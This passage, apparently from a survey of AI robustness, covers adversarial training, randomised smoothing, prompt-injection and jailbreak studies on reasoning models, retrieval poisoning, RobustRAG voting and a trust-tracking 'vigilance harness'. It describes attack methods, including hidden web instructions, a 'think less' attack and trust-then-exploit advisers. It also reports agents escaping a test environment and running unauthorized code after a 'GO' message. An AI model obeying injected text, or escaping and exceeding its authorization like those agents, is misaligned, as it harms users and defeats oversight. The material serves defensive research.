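Each training step in the CIFAR-10 loop needs seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the update, so it takes about eight times as much computing as ordinary training. The cost in accuracy is harder to see, because papers on robust models rarely report how well an ordinary model does. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, therefore compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model he lists for each test, with the limit on changes as a share of the full range of each colour value:

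| Test | Largest change | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model on ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary models overstates the accuracy lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have other architectures or more training data. Where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust model was less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

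His newest models date from 2024, and at least one stronger result exists. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, cites AdvXL, a model that scores 71% under attack on ImageNet at 4/255 and 83.9% on ordinary photos. It has about a billion parameters and trained on about five billion examples. It still gets almost three in ten photos wrong when they are altered in ways few people would notice.

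Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of change that developers include in it. Zaremba and colleagues consider this the method's more fundamental weakness, because developers can't list every possible attack in advance. If the marketplace trains its scanner on faint changes to every pixel, a seller can still try to fool it with a bright sticker on the fryer. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply when changes slightly exceeded the limit used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust models using several measures of a change's size and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

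### A guarantee from random noise

Accuracy under attack shows only how a model fared against the attacks that someone tried. Randomised smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer:

1. Make many copies of the image and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
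2. Classify all the copies and return the most common class.
3. Estimate p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets this class, and p_B, the probability of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. An alteration cannot change the answer if its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is less than 0.64.

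The recall scanner shows where the radius comes from. Suppose a photo has a score of 0.64. Noise of 0.5 per pixel changes the score with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.5, so the score falls below zero only if the noise lowers it by more than 1.28 standard deviations. This happens to 10% of the noisy copies, so p_A = 0.9. A change of length R can lower the score by at most R, because the weight vector has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so the shortest successful attack has length 0.64. By the theorem, a linear classifier is the worst case, so any other classifier with the same two probabilities is at least as safe.

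The seller's change of 0.01 per pixel has a length of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.0, so this certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate covers an equal change to every pixel only up to 0.0064 per pixel, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The noise needed for this protection has a length of about 50, nearly 80 times the certified radius, because random changes are much less effective than deliberately chosen ones.

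A program has to estimate p_A from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, p_A is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.91. More noise can increase the radius further, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed classifiers. It also reports that smoothing made certificates possible for classifiers as large as those for ImageNet.

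### What the certificate leaves uncovered

A certificate guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the answer, but the answer may be wrong. If the scanner mistakes a recalled fryer for a safe one, smoothing can certify the mistake. Turning the camera a little or moving a lamp can also change the pixels by far more than the radius the certificate covers, even though a person would see the same fryer.

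Certificates of this kind are even less useful for changes in meaning and wording. Adding "not" to "the fan is quiet" reverses its meaning, while "you can barely hear it running" means almost the same as the original but shares no words with it. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow the reversal and exclude the paraphrase. A fake review written from scratch isn't a small change to any genuine review, so a certificate for a radius around genuine reviews doesn't cover it. Engstrom and colleagues agree that bounded changes are a very small part of what models should withstand.

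### Does longer reasoning help?

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether reasoning for longer before answering protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from attacks, without training either model on those attacks. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker had filled with examples of wrong answers. In another, they had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions to output "COMPROMISED" instead. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

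Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. Averages at the three middle levels ranged only from 15.6 to 16.8.

Longer reasoning did little to help with requests where the rules were unclear. An attacking model could remove the obvious bad intent from a harmful request and ask for general information on the same subject, which the rules might allow. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself with a "think less" attack, a prompt that makes the model cut its reasoning short. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor could watch for unusually short reasoning. The study's image tests were weaker evidence because the altered images had been designed to fool Google's Bard, not o1.

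In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models. They stopped each model's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, or added the word "Wait" to keep it going if it finished early. Raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

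The result reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself. With 100 tokens, about 90% of R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning texts passed the injection test, but with 16,000 tokens fewer than 20% did. Each extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear. If the chance were 0.01% per token, it would add up to 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Harmful text in the reasoning matters if outsiders can read it, for example when it contains a password, or if the model can use tools before it finishes reasoning.

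Tests on newer models gave mixed results. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that most of the nine frontier reasoning models they tested held up significantly better under pressure over several turns of conversation than models without this kind of reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that longer reasoning made models more vulnerable. Under the same disturbances, its measure of alignment failures rose to 20.8% at a reasoning depth of 2,048 and 33.1% at 4,096. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, found that models that reason in internal vectors instead of words were generally easier to attack.

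*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, and so helps most in models that are already robust. In its image experiments, less robust models also began to benefit once the attacks were weaker. If this is right, longer reasoning works best alongside adversarial training and can't replace it. Developers would also need to test each model at several reasoning lengths, since a setting that protects one model may not protect another.

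## Weighing a document against what the model already knows

Many AI assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents that match the user's question and the language model reads them before it answers. This gives the model facts it never learned, such as today's price of an air fryer, but the documents may be irrelevant, out of date or false.

The model should ignore an irrelevant document. When a relevant document contradicts what it learned in training, it should change its answer only if the document is strong enough evidence. It can err by adopting a false claim or by ignoring a true update. A model that ignored every document would never adopt a false claim from one, so a useful test has to measure both errors.

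### Irrelevant text

Suppose a shop sells 40 fryers on Friday and 50 on Saturday, and five of Saturday's have dented boxes. The shop has sold 90 fryers, but a model might subtract the five. Shi and colleagues tested for such mistakes in 2023 with GSM-IC, a set of school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-NoOp, whose added clauses seem relevant, and reported that accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

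Later work supports a narrower conclusion. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) examines the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B as it solves problems like these. The model strips away the story, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates the result. The irrelevant clause mainly disrupts the planning stage, through a small set of attention heads (components that move information between words). Adjusting the strength of some of these heads corrected about half of the failures, so in those cases the model could solve the problem but had planned the wrong operations.

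Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell when they changed only the names and numbers in a problem. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test with 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

Recent open models often cope well with irrelevant statements in simple logic problems. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to problems that took four steps of deduction. Most models stayed accurate with 32 extra rules, and several, including the fairly small Qwen3.5-9B, made no mistakes with 128. But DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

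Text that resembles the question does more damage. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of unhelpful text to 11 existing tests: a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage that a language model had written to look relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored as follows:

| Added text | Competition maths (AIME25) | Questions that need several documents (MultiHopRAG) | Retail customer service (TauBench) | Mean of 11 tests |
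|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 84.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| Random document | 81.3 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Unrelated chat | 83.3 | 82.8 | 40.0 | 67.3 |
| Passage that looks relevant | 83.2 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 57.0 |

The last column is an ordinary average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, and report a larger fall, from 77.8 to 48.0. They also found that access to tools such as a search program raised scores on clean input but lowered them when the input contained distracting text. They attribute this to models relying too readily on tool output and carrying mistakes from one step into the next.

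### False hints and false premises

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, tested a very simple kind of false information. They gave eight open models multiple-choice questions and added a line such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" when A was wrong. In a control test, the hint was right. The two Llama 3.1 models had these accuracies:

| Model and test | No hint | False hint | True hint |
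|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 68% | 14% | 100% |
| 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 82% | 58% | 99% |
| 8B, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| 70B, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42% | 3% | 100% |

On general-knowledge questions, the larger model resisted many of the false hints but still used the true ones. It wasn't simply ignoring the prompt, because when Samsami and colleagues told the models to choose a wrong answer on purpose, its accuracy fell to 18%, compared with 43% for the smaller model.

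The larger model knew fewer of the answers on graduate-level science, and there it seems to have followed nearly every hint, true or false. Following a hint is reasonable when the model has no idea of the answer, but it also lost almost all of the 42% of answers it had got right (some of them presumably by luck). On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, false hints cut its accuracy from 66% to 3%, so size alone is not a reliable defence.

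ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Wu, Wu and Zou, showed that a wrong document can make a model drop a correct answer, and that a correct document can fix a wrong one. Models were more likely to follow a document if their confidence in their own answer was low. They were also more likely to adopt a small, plausible error than an absurd one.

Models can also recognise a falsehood in one setting and repeat it in another. *MisinfoBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, mostly from 2024. GPT-4o spotted every question with a false premise, but when it was given fabricated material and told to answer from it, it gave the true answer only 10% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this second task, with 32%, and the average was 9%. The scores are low partly because the models were following the instruction to use the material.

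The user's tone also matters, but its effect varies between models. Sakib, Das and Ahmed (2025), in *Battling Misinformation*, put false premises into questions for eight small open models. Six of the models corrected fewer premises that followed "As we know" than premises that followed "I think". Phi 3 did the opposite, missing 53% of the confident falsehoods and 92% of the tentative ones. The models missed falsehoods about obscure facts most often. Some of the falsehoods are debatable, however, such as the claim that the Sistine Chapel is in Rome (it is in Vatican City, which Rome surrounds).

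### When an instruction to check backfires

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured both kinds of mistake on 3,629 questions about dated news events. They first asked each model the questions without a document to see whether it knew the answers. Then they supplied a passage that supported the true answer, a false one or neither, and varied the instructions.

The "Baseline" instructions told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. The "Verify" instructions told it to check whether the passage was trustworthy, then answer from the passage or decline. Two of the models gave these results for events from before the end of their training data:

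| Model | Instructions | Adopted the false answer from a false passage | Correct with a true passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Baseline | 42.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Verify | 74.8% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | Baseline | 33.9% | 85.8% |
| o4-mini | Verify | 87.0% | 64.2% |

Asking the models for a check made both mistakes more common. They often dropped answers they had known when the passage was false, and often declined to answer when it was true.

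This is probably because "Verify" also gives the passage priority over the model's own knowledge. Lai and Huang separated the two parts on 902 questions about recent events. Giving the passage priority without a check led five models to adopt about 97% of the false answers. Adding the check lowered that figure in all five, though the wording of the prompts also differed in other ways.

A third set of instructions warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On the older events, GPT-5.1 had lost 552 correct answers under "Verify", and these instructions restored 546 of them. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one percentage point of the baseline for all five models.

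A warning helps much less when the model has no relevant knowledge. For events after their training data ended, the models adopted between 72% and 94% of the false answers even under "Baseline". On the 902 recent questions, the warning lowered the share of false answers o4-mini adopted only from 82.3% to 75.2%, and reduced its accuracy by 2.5 points when the passages were true. Each passage was shown alone and without a source, so the models couldn't compare documents or judge who had written them.

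### Documents that used to be right

Some documents mislead a model only because they are out of date, like the old air fryer review. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, such as doctors no longer recommending a treatment. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added one outdated document.

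On the medical questions, the document overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones. A rule against trusting documents would be a poor remedy, because up-to-date documents corrected 97–100% of the medical answers that six open models had got wrong.

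Giving the models dates did not solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each of 50 old documents twice, changing only the date of the question. The models should have used the old recommendation on the earlier date and the current one on the later date. Qwen2.5-72B used the old recommendation only 12 percentage points less often on the later date, and Llama-3.1-70B only 14. When the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. A statement such as "replaced by the 2026 model in March" is therefore more useful than a page's publication date.

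### How much one document should count

Bayes' rule can show how far a document should change an answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to the claim that a fryer's basket is dishwasher-safe. A document that is right 80% of the time contradicts the claim. The chance of seeing that contradiction is 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so the odds of 19 to 1 fall by a factor of four:

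(0.95/0.05) × (0.2/0.8) = 4.75, or a probability of 4.75/5.75 ≈ 0.83.

The model should keep its answer but hold it less firmly, and it could tell the user about the disagreement.

If three such documents contradict the claim and their errors are independent, each one divides the odds by four. The odds become 19/64 ≈ 0.30, a probability of about 0.23, and the model should change its answer. But if all three copied the same original, the second and third add no evidence. They would contradict the claim whether or not the original was right, so the probability should stay near 0.83.

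Often the model can't tell whether the documents are copies. If c is the probability that they share one origin, and copying is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the odds are

19 × [0.2c + 0.008(1 − c)] / [0.8c + 0.512(1 − c)],

where 0.008 is 0.2³ and 0.512 is 0.8³.

| Chance that all three share one origin | Probability that the model's claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.49 |
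| 50% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.83 |

Even a 10% chance that three sources copied a single original matters a lot. If each source is wrong 20% of the time, three independent sources are all wrong only 0.8% of the time, whereas three copies of one original are all wrong 20% of the time.

The starting probability also has to be realistic. If the model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a single contradicting document should lower its confidence to 50%. If there is a 10% chance that the maker has switched to a basket that isn't dishwasher-safe since the model was trained, the starting probability should be 0.855, and one document lowers it to about 0.60. The document's reliability of 0.8 is also an estimate, and it depends partly on what the author stands to gain.

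### Filtering for relevance

The simplest defence removes unhelpful documents before the model reads them:

1. A search program retrieves a list of passages, perhaps 20.
2. A second program scores how well each passage matches the question.
3. The system drops passages that score below a threshold and puts the rest in order.
4. The language model answers from the passages that remain.

Filtering by score works best on random documents, which score low. Passages that merely look relevant score high, and even a few of them can reduce accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) kept the input length fixed and gradually replaced easy distractors with ones that were hard to tell from the right passage. In most settings, the first 10% of hard distractors caused a disproportionate share of the total loss in accuracy. Removing half of the hard distractors may therefore help very little. A stricter threshold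 removes more, but it may also discard the passage with the answer.

A relevance score doesn't measure truth either. A false statement about a basket's capacity matches a question about capacity as well as a true one. Ahmed and colleagues added each document's date to the score so that newer documents ranked higher. This reduced by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. The gains were small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could put the outdated document first.

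### Training on good and bad passages

Developers can also train the model itself to deal with bad passages. The training data needs a mixture of useful and useless passages, because a model can learn to copy from whatever it reads if every passage contains the right answer, or to ignore all passages if none of them help. Lee and colleagues built their training data from questions in four forms: alone, with a helpful hint, with a distracting text, and with both.

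They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Their own method, Rationale-Aware Reward, adds a reward for picking out the helpful information in the model's reasoning. The table gives harmonic means over the 11 tests with passages that only looked relevant:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Score |
|---|---|
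| No extra training | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 |
| Reward for correct answers and for finding the helpful information | 33.4 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result of fine-tuning to forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier skills. But fine-tuning raised the score of another small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 6.3 to 14.7. Rewarding correct answers accounted for most of Qwen's gain. A correct answer can also come from luck or memory, and the extra reward favours attempts that reach it through the useful text.

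The distractors in this training data were unhelpful rather than persuasive and false. A model that has learned to ignore them may still accept a well-written page that gives the wrong capacity, because the page appears to contain exactly the information needed.

### Answering from each document separately

When a model reads all the documents together, one of them can change how it treats the rest, for example with a line claiming that the other pages are out of date. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, prevents this by keeping the documents apart:

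1. Retrieve a fixed number of passages, such as ten.
2. Ask the model the question once for each passage, showing it only that passage and allowing it to answer "I don't know".
3. Discard the "I don't know" answers.
4. Combine the rest. For short answers, a vote is enough. For longer ones, collect the keywords from each answer, keep those that appear in enough of them, and have the model write a final answer from these keywords alone.

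Suppose seven of ten passages lead to the answer "5.5 litres", one leads to "4 litres" and two lead to "I don't know". An attacker who replaces two of the seven can cut "5.5 litres" to five votes and raise "4 litres" to three, but "5.5 litres" still wins. Replacing three would produce a tie at four votes each. In general, an attacker who controls m passages can't change the result if the winner leads by more than 2m votes before the attack.

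This guarantee holds for any text the attacker might write, including hidden instructions, because each passage can affect only one answer. A system can apply the same rule after counting the votes. If the lead is more than 2m and at most m passages are corrupt, the same answer would have won without the attack. The keyword version similarly considers every set of keywords the attacker could cause the system to keep and finds the worst answer that could result.

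The guarantee protects the result of the vote, which may still be wrong. If most honest pages repeat an old specification, the vote will return it. Separate reading also requires about ten times as many calls to the model, though each is shorter. It can also fail when a question needs facts from two documents, such as the total cost of a fryer when one page gives the price and another the delivery charge.

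*ReliabilityRAG*, a successor that Shen, Imana and colleagues published in 2025, also considers each document's likely reliability, using signals such as search rank. It checks which documents contradict one another and looks for the largest group without contradictions, favoring more reliable documents. This helps if an attacker finds it harder to reach the top of the search results than the bottom.

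Both methods assume that the attacker controls only a limited number of the retrieved documents. That assumption fails if one seller has placed the same claim on six of the ten pages, as can happen with organised promotion or when few other pages cover the question. The six copies then win the vote, although by the calculation above they may deserve no more weight than one. A system should try to group documents by origin before it counts, and give each group a single vote. If copied text is reworded too well for the system to recognise it, the guarantee no longer applies.

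## Judging a source by its motives and record

A document that is right 80% of the time should change an AI assistant's answer more than one that is right 60% of the time, but the assistant has to estimate those figures. One way is to consider who wrote the document and why. Adjusting trust in a statement to the competence, motives and record of its source is called epistemic vigilance.

Poor competence and selfish motives lead to different kinds of error. A neighbour who knows little about air fryers will make mostly random mistakes. An engineer at the manufacturer knows much more, but any misleading advice they give will probably favour the company's own fryer. Vigilance about a source's motives is called motivational vigilance. People develop it partly by learning how others try to persuade them.

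### Reasoning backwards from a recommendation

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with a mathematical model of vigilance from psychology. It assumes that a speaker weighs the listener's benefit against personal gain. If the listener takes action a, the speaker values the result at

R(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a),

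where R_L is the listener's reward, R_S is the speaker's, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker chooses a statement u with a probability proportional to

exp(β × Σ R(a) × π(a | u)).

The sum runs over the listener's possible actions, and π(a | u) is the probability that a trusting listener would take action a after hearing u. A higher β means the speaker more consistently picks the statement that best serves these aims.

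A vigilant listener knows that speakers behave like this and uses Bayes' rule to infer the product's quality from what the speaker says. The listener compares how likely the speaker would be to say u if the product were good and if it were bad, averaging over any uncertainty about the speaker's benevolence and rewards.

Suppose a fryer is equally likely to be good (worth +1 to the buyer) or bad (−1), and a trusting buyer will buy it only if the speaker recommends it. With β = 3, the speaker recommends it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3R)), where R is the value the speaker puts on a purchase. A stranger with λ = 0.2 and a commission worth 1 values the sale of a bad fryer at 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, and so recommends it 86% of the time. The same stranger recommends a good fryer 95% of the time. The recommendation therefore raises the chance that the fryer is good only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95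 + 0.86) ≈ 53%. Other speakers are more informative:

| Speaker who recommends the fryer | Chance that it is good, without a commission | The same, with a commission |
|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | 92% | 87% |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 65% | 53% |

The friend's recommendation is stronger evidence even with a commission than the stranger's is without one. If the paid stranger does not recommend the fryer, the chance that it is good falls to 25%, so the buyer learns much more from this stranger's silence than from praise.

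### How language models respond to motives

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a counting game. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained, and the second player had a harder version of it. The second player then saw either advice from the first player, which could be dishonest, or the first player's real answer, which the game described as "spied". Both models moved their estimates less after advice than after spying, as people do. They also moved less when the players were competing than when they shared the reward.

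Prompting the models to reason step by step made them give more weight to the other player's number. In three of the four cases, they moved more than 60% of the way towards it, whereas people moved about 34% of the way after advice and 37% after spying.

The second experiment tested finer distinctions. In settings from finance, real estate and medicine, each of four characters recommended an option under each of four incentives. The language models rated the option after each recommendation. In separate conversations, they also rated each character's trustworthiness and how much each incentive was worth to the speaker. Wu and colleagues put these last two ratings into the mathematical model to calculate how much each recommendation should have counted.

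The four large models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlated closely with human judgements (r = 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and somewhat less closely with the mathematical model (0.79 to 0.91). Three early reasoning models did worse, at 0.64 to 0.86 with human judgements and 0.33 to 0.72 with the mathematical model. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the mathematical model was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it advised a user who had received one.

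For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. Three of the models rated the quality of each product, the trustworthiness of the channel and the value of the deal to the channel. The correlations with the mathematical model were now all below 0.2 and averaged about 0.06. The models did better on short segments than on long ones, which suggests the extra detail distracted them.

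Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the average correlation to about 0.18. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4o improved the most, from about zero to 0.31, but this was still far below its results in the second experiment.

These correlations measure how consistent a model's judgements are with one another, and a model could be consistent but wrong about every product. The low figures for YouTube may exaggerate the problem. All 300 speakers were being paid, so their incentives probably varied less than those in the controlled experiment, and less variation makes a correlation harder to detect. The models may also have used evidence about competence, which the mathematical model leaves out.

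A model's impression of a text is a poor substitute for information about its source. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (*Do You Trust Me?*, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small models as they processed accounts of shopping experiences. The best classifier for each model predicted whether human readers had found an account trustworthy with 62% to 67% accuracy, but readers can also find a fake account trustworthy.

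### Following advice that the model rates as harmful

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested newer models on tasks where trusting the wrong adviser could do damage. They cite an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and communicated through a makeshift message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm outside systems, but after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorization and ran unauthorized code.

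Their experiments used six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download of a video game among websites that contained scams and viruses (4 tasks)
- choosing the best of four second-hand listings, one of which was a real scam (10 tasks)
- choosing which of four code changes would fix a security flaw (10 tasks).

A second language model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser. It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead. In one task, the helpful adviser urged caution about a classic car offered at half the usual price, while the malicious one presented the low price as a saving.

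Without advice, the models solved 71.2% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91.1%, and malicious advice cut it to 30.6%. Being good at a task did little to protect a model from malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the web tasks without advice and none with malicious advice, though its score on the code tasks fell by only 10 percentage points.

The models could often tell that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible), malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers conclude that the models failed because of naive trust rather than an inability to judge the advice. They suggest that training models to satisfy users may have caused this trust, but did not test this.

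The ratings came from a separate question, so a model may not have made that judgement while choosing an action. Some ratings were also weak, with Claude Opus 4.8 giving malicious advice an average of −0.17 and even helpful advice averaging 0.05 in the web tasks. The figures for individual models are rough because there were so few tasks, with one web task accounting for 25 points and one listing or code task for 10.

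### Calculating trust in an adviser

Robinson and colleagues then built what they call a vigilance harness, a program that keeps the adviser's arguments away from the decision. For each piece of advice, it works as follows:

1. One query to the model reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. A second query rates where that action would lead, from −1 to 1, without seeing the advice. Call this rating v.
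3. A third query chooses the action that the model would take on its own, without seeing the advice or the rating.
4. The program updates its trust in the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5.
5. It compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds without help, and chooses an action.

The update first converts the rating into the likelihood that a benevolent adviser would give such advice, b = (1 + v)/2, and the likelihood that a malicious one would, m = 1 − b. Bayes' rule then gives the probability p that the adviser is benevolent, and trust moves part of the way towards it:

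p = bλ / (bλ + m(1 − λ))

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (p − λ).

Robinson and colleagues set α, which controls step size, to 0.5. The program gives the model's own choice a weight of τ and the adviser's choice a weight of λ, and takes the action with the larger total weight. So when the two choices differ, it follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ.

They compared the harness with a simpler defence, a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative and that the model should follow it only if it believed it was correct:

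| Defence | Tasks solved with malicious advice | Tasks solved with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness recovered 36.4 points when the advice was malicious and lost 17.2 points when the advice was helpful. An agent that ignored every adviser would have scored 71.2% in both cases. The harness did slightly better than that with helpful advice and slightly worse with malicious advice, so it protected the models largely by making them ignore the adviser.

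The equations suggest why. After one piece of good advice, trust is 0.5 + 0.25v², where v is the model's rating of the advice. If the threshold τ is 0.7, the program follows a first piece of advice only when the model rates it above 0.89. The listing and code tasks involve a single decision, so the adviser has no chance to earn more trust (assuming that λ restarts at 0.5 for each task). Helpful advice about listings had an average rating of 0.65, which gives a trust of only about 0.6.

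If τ is too low, the program follows tips it should reject. Trust after one bad tip is 0.5 − 0.25v², which is never below 0.25. With τ at 0.2, the program therefore follows every first tip, even one the model rates at −1. In the experiments with this setting, the models solved none of the listing or code tasks when the advice was malicious.

The harness also depends on good ratings. In another test, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the models were worse at recognizing harmful moves, and the warning in the prompt protected them better than the harness did.

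### Exploiting a good record

An adviser who gives several pieces of advice can build up trust and then use it. Suppose α is 0.5, τ is 0.7, and a website gives a shopping agent three good tips, which the model rates at 0.8, followed by two bad ones, which it rates at −0.6:

| Tip | Rating (v) | Trust after the tip | Does the agent follow it over its own choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.66 | No |
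| 2 | 0.8 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 5 | −0.6 | 0.68 | No |

The fourth tip lowers trust, but not below 0.7, so the agent follows advice the model has rated as harmful. If the website gives another good tip before each further bad one, trust moves between about 0.85 and 0.77, and the agent follows every bad tip. Robinson and colleagues did not test an adviser who behaves like this.

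The weakness arises because the rating affects the decision only through the adviser's overall record. Rejecting every tip with a negative rating would stop this attack, but not a tip whose harm the model fails to detect, such as a link to a convincing fake shop. Checking how earlier tips turned out could reveal some of these harmful tips, but the harness never does this. A site can also earn a real record of good outcomes on cheap purchases and then mislead the agent about an expensive one, so the record should count for less when the stakes are much higher than they were when the adviser earned it.

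Greater suspicion can also be dangerous. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one AI agent has information about a fatal room and can warn the others. In the 79 runs where this agent was honest, 44% of the agents that expressed scepticism about the warnings entered the fatal room, compared with 21% of the others. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%. This doesn't prove that scepticism caused the deaths. However, the sceptical agents don't seem to have argued against the warnings because a plan had already assigned them to the fatal room, since only 15 of the 237 agents had been assigned there and they were less sceptical than the rest.

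### What a seller leaves out

A seller who doesn't mention a fryer's loud fan has made no false statement that a rating could reflect. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a sufficiently sceptical buyer can defeat this tactic. In the paper's model, a salesman can report or conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them, for example because the buyer can check them or the law forbids false advertising.

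Suppose fryers come in five equally common noise grades, from 1 (loudest) to 5 (quietest), and every maker knows its own grade:

1. If no maker publishes a grade, buyers assume the average, 3. Makers of grades 4 and 5 gain by publishing theirs.
2. Silence now means grade 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so makers of grade 3 publish too.
3. Silence then means grade 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so makers of grade 2 publish.
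4. Only makers of grade 1 remain silent, and buyers know what their silence means.

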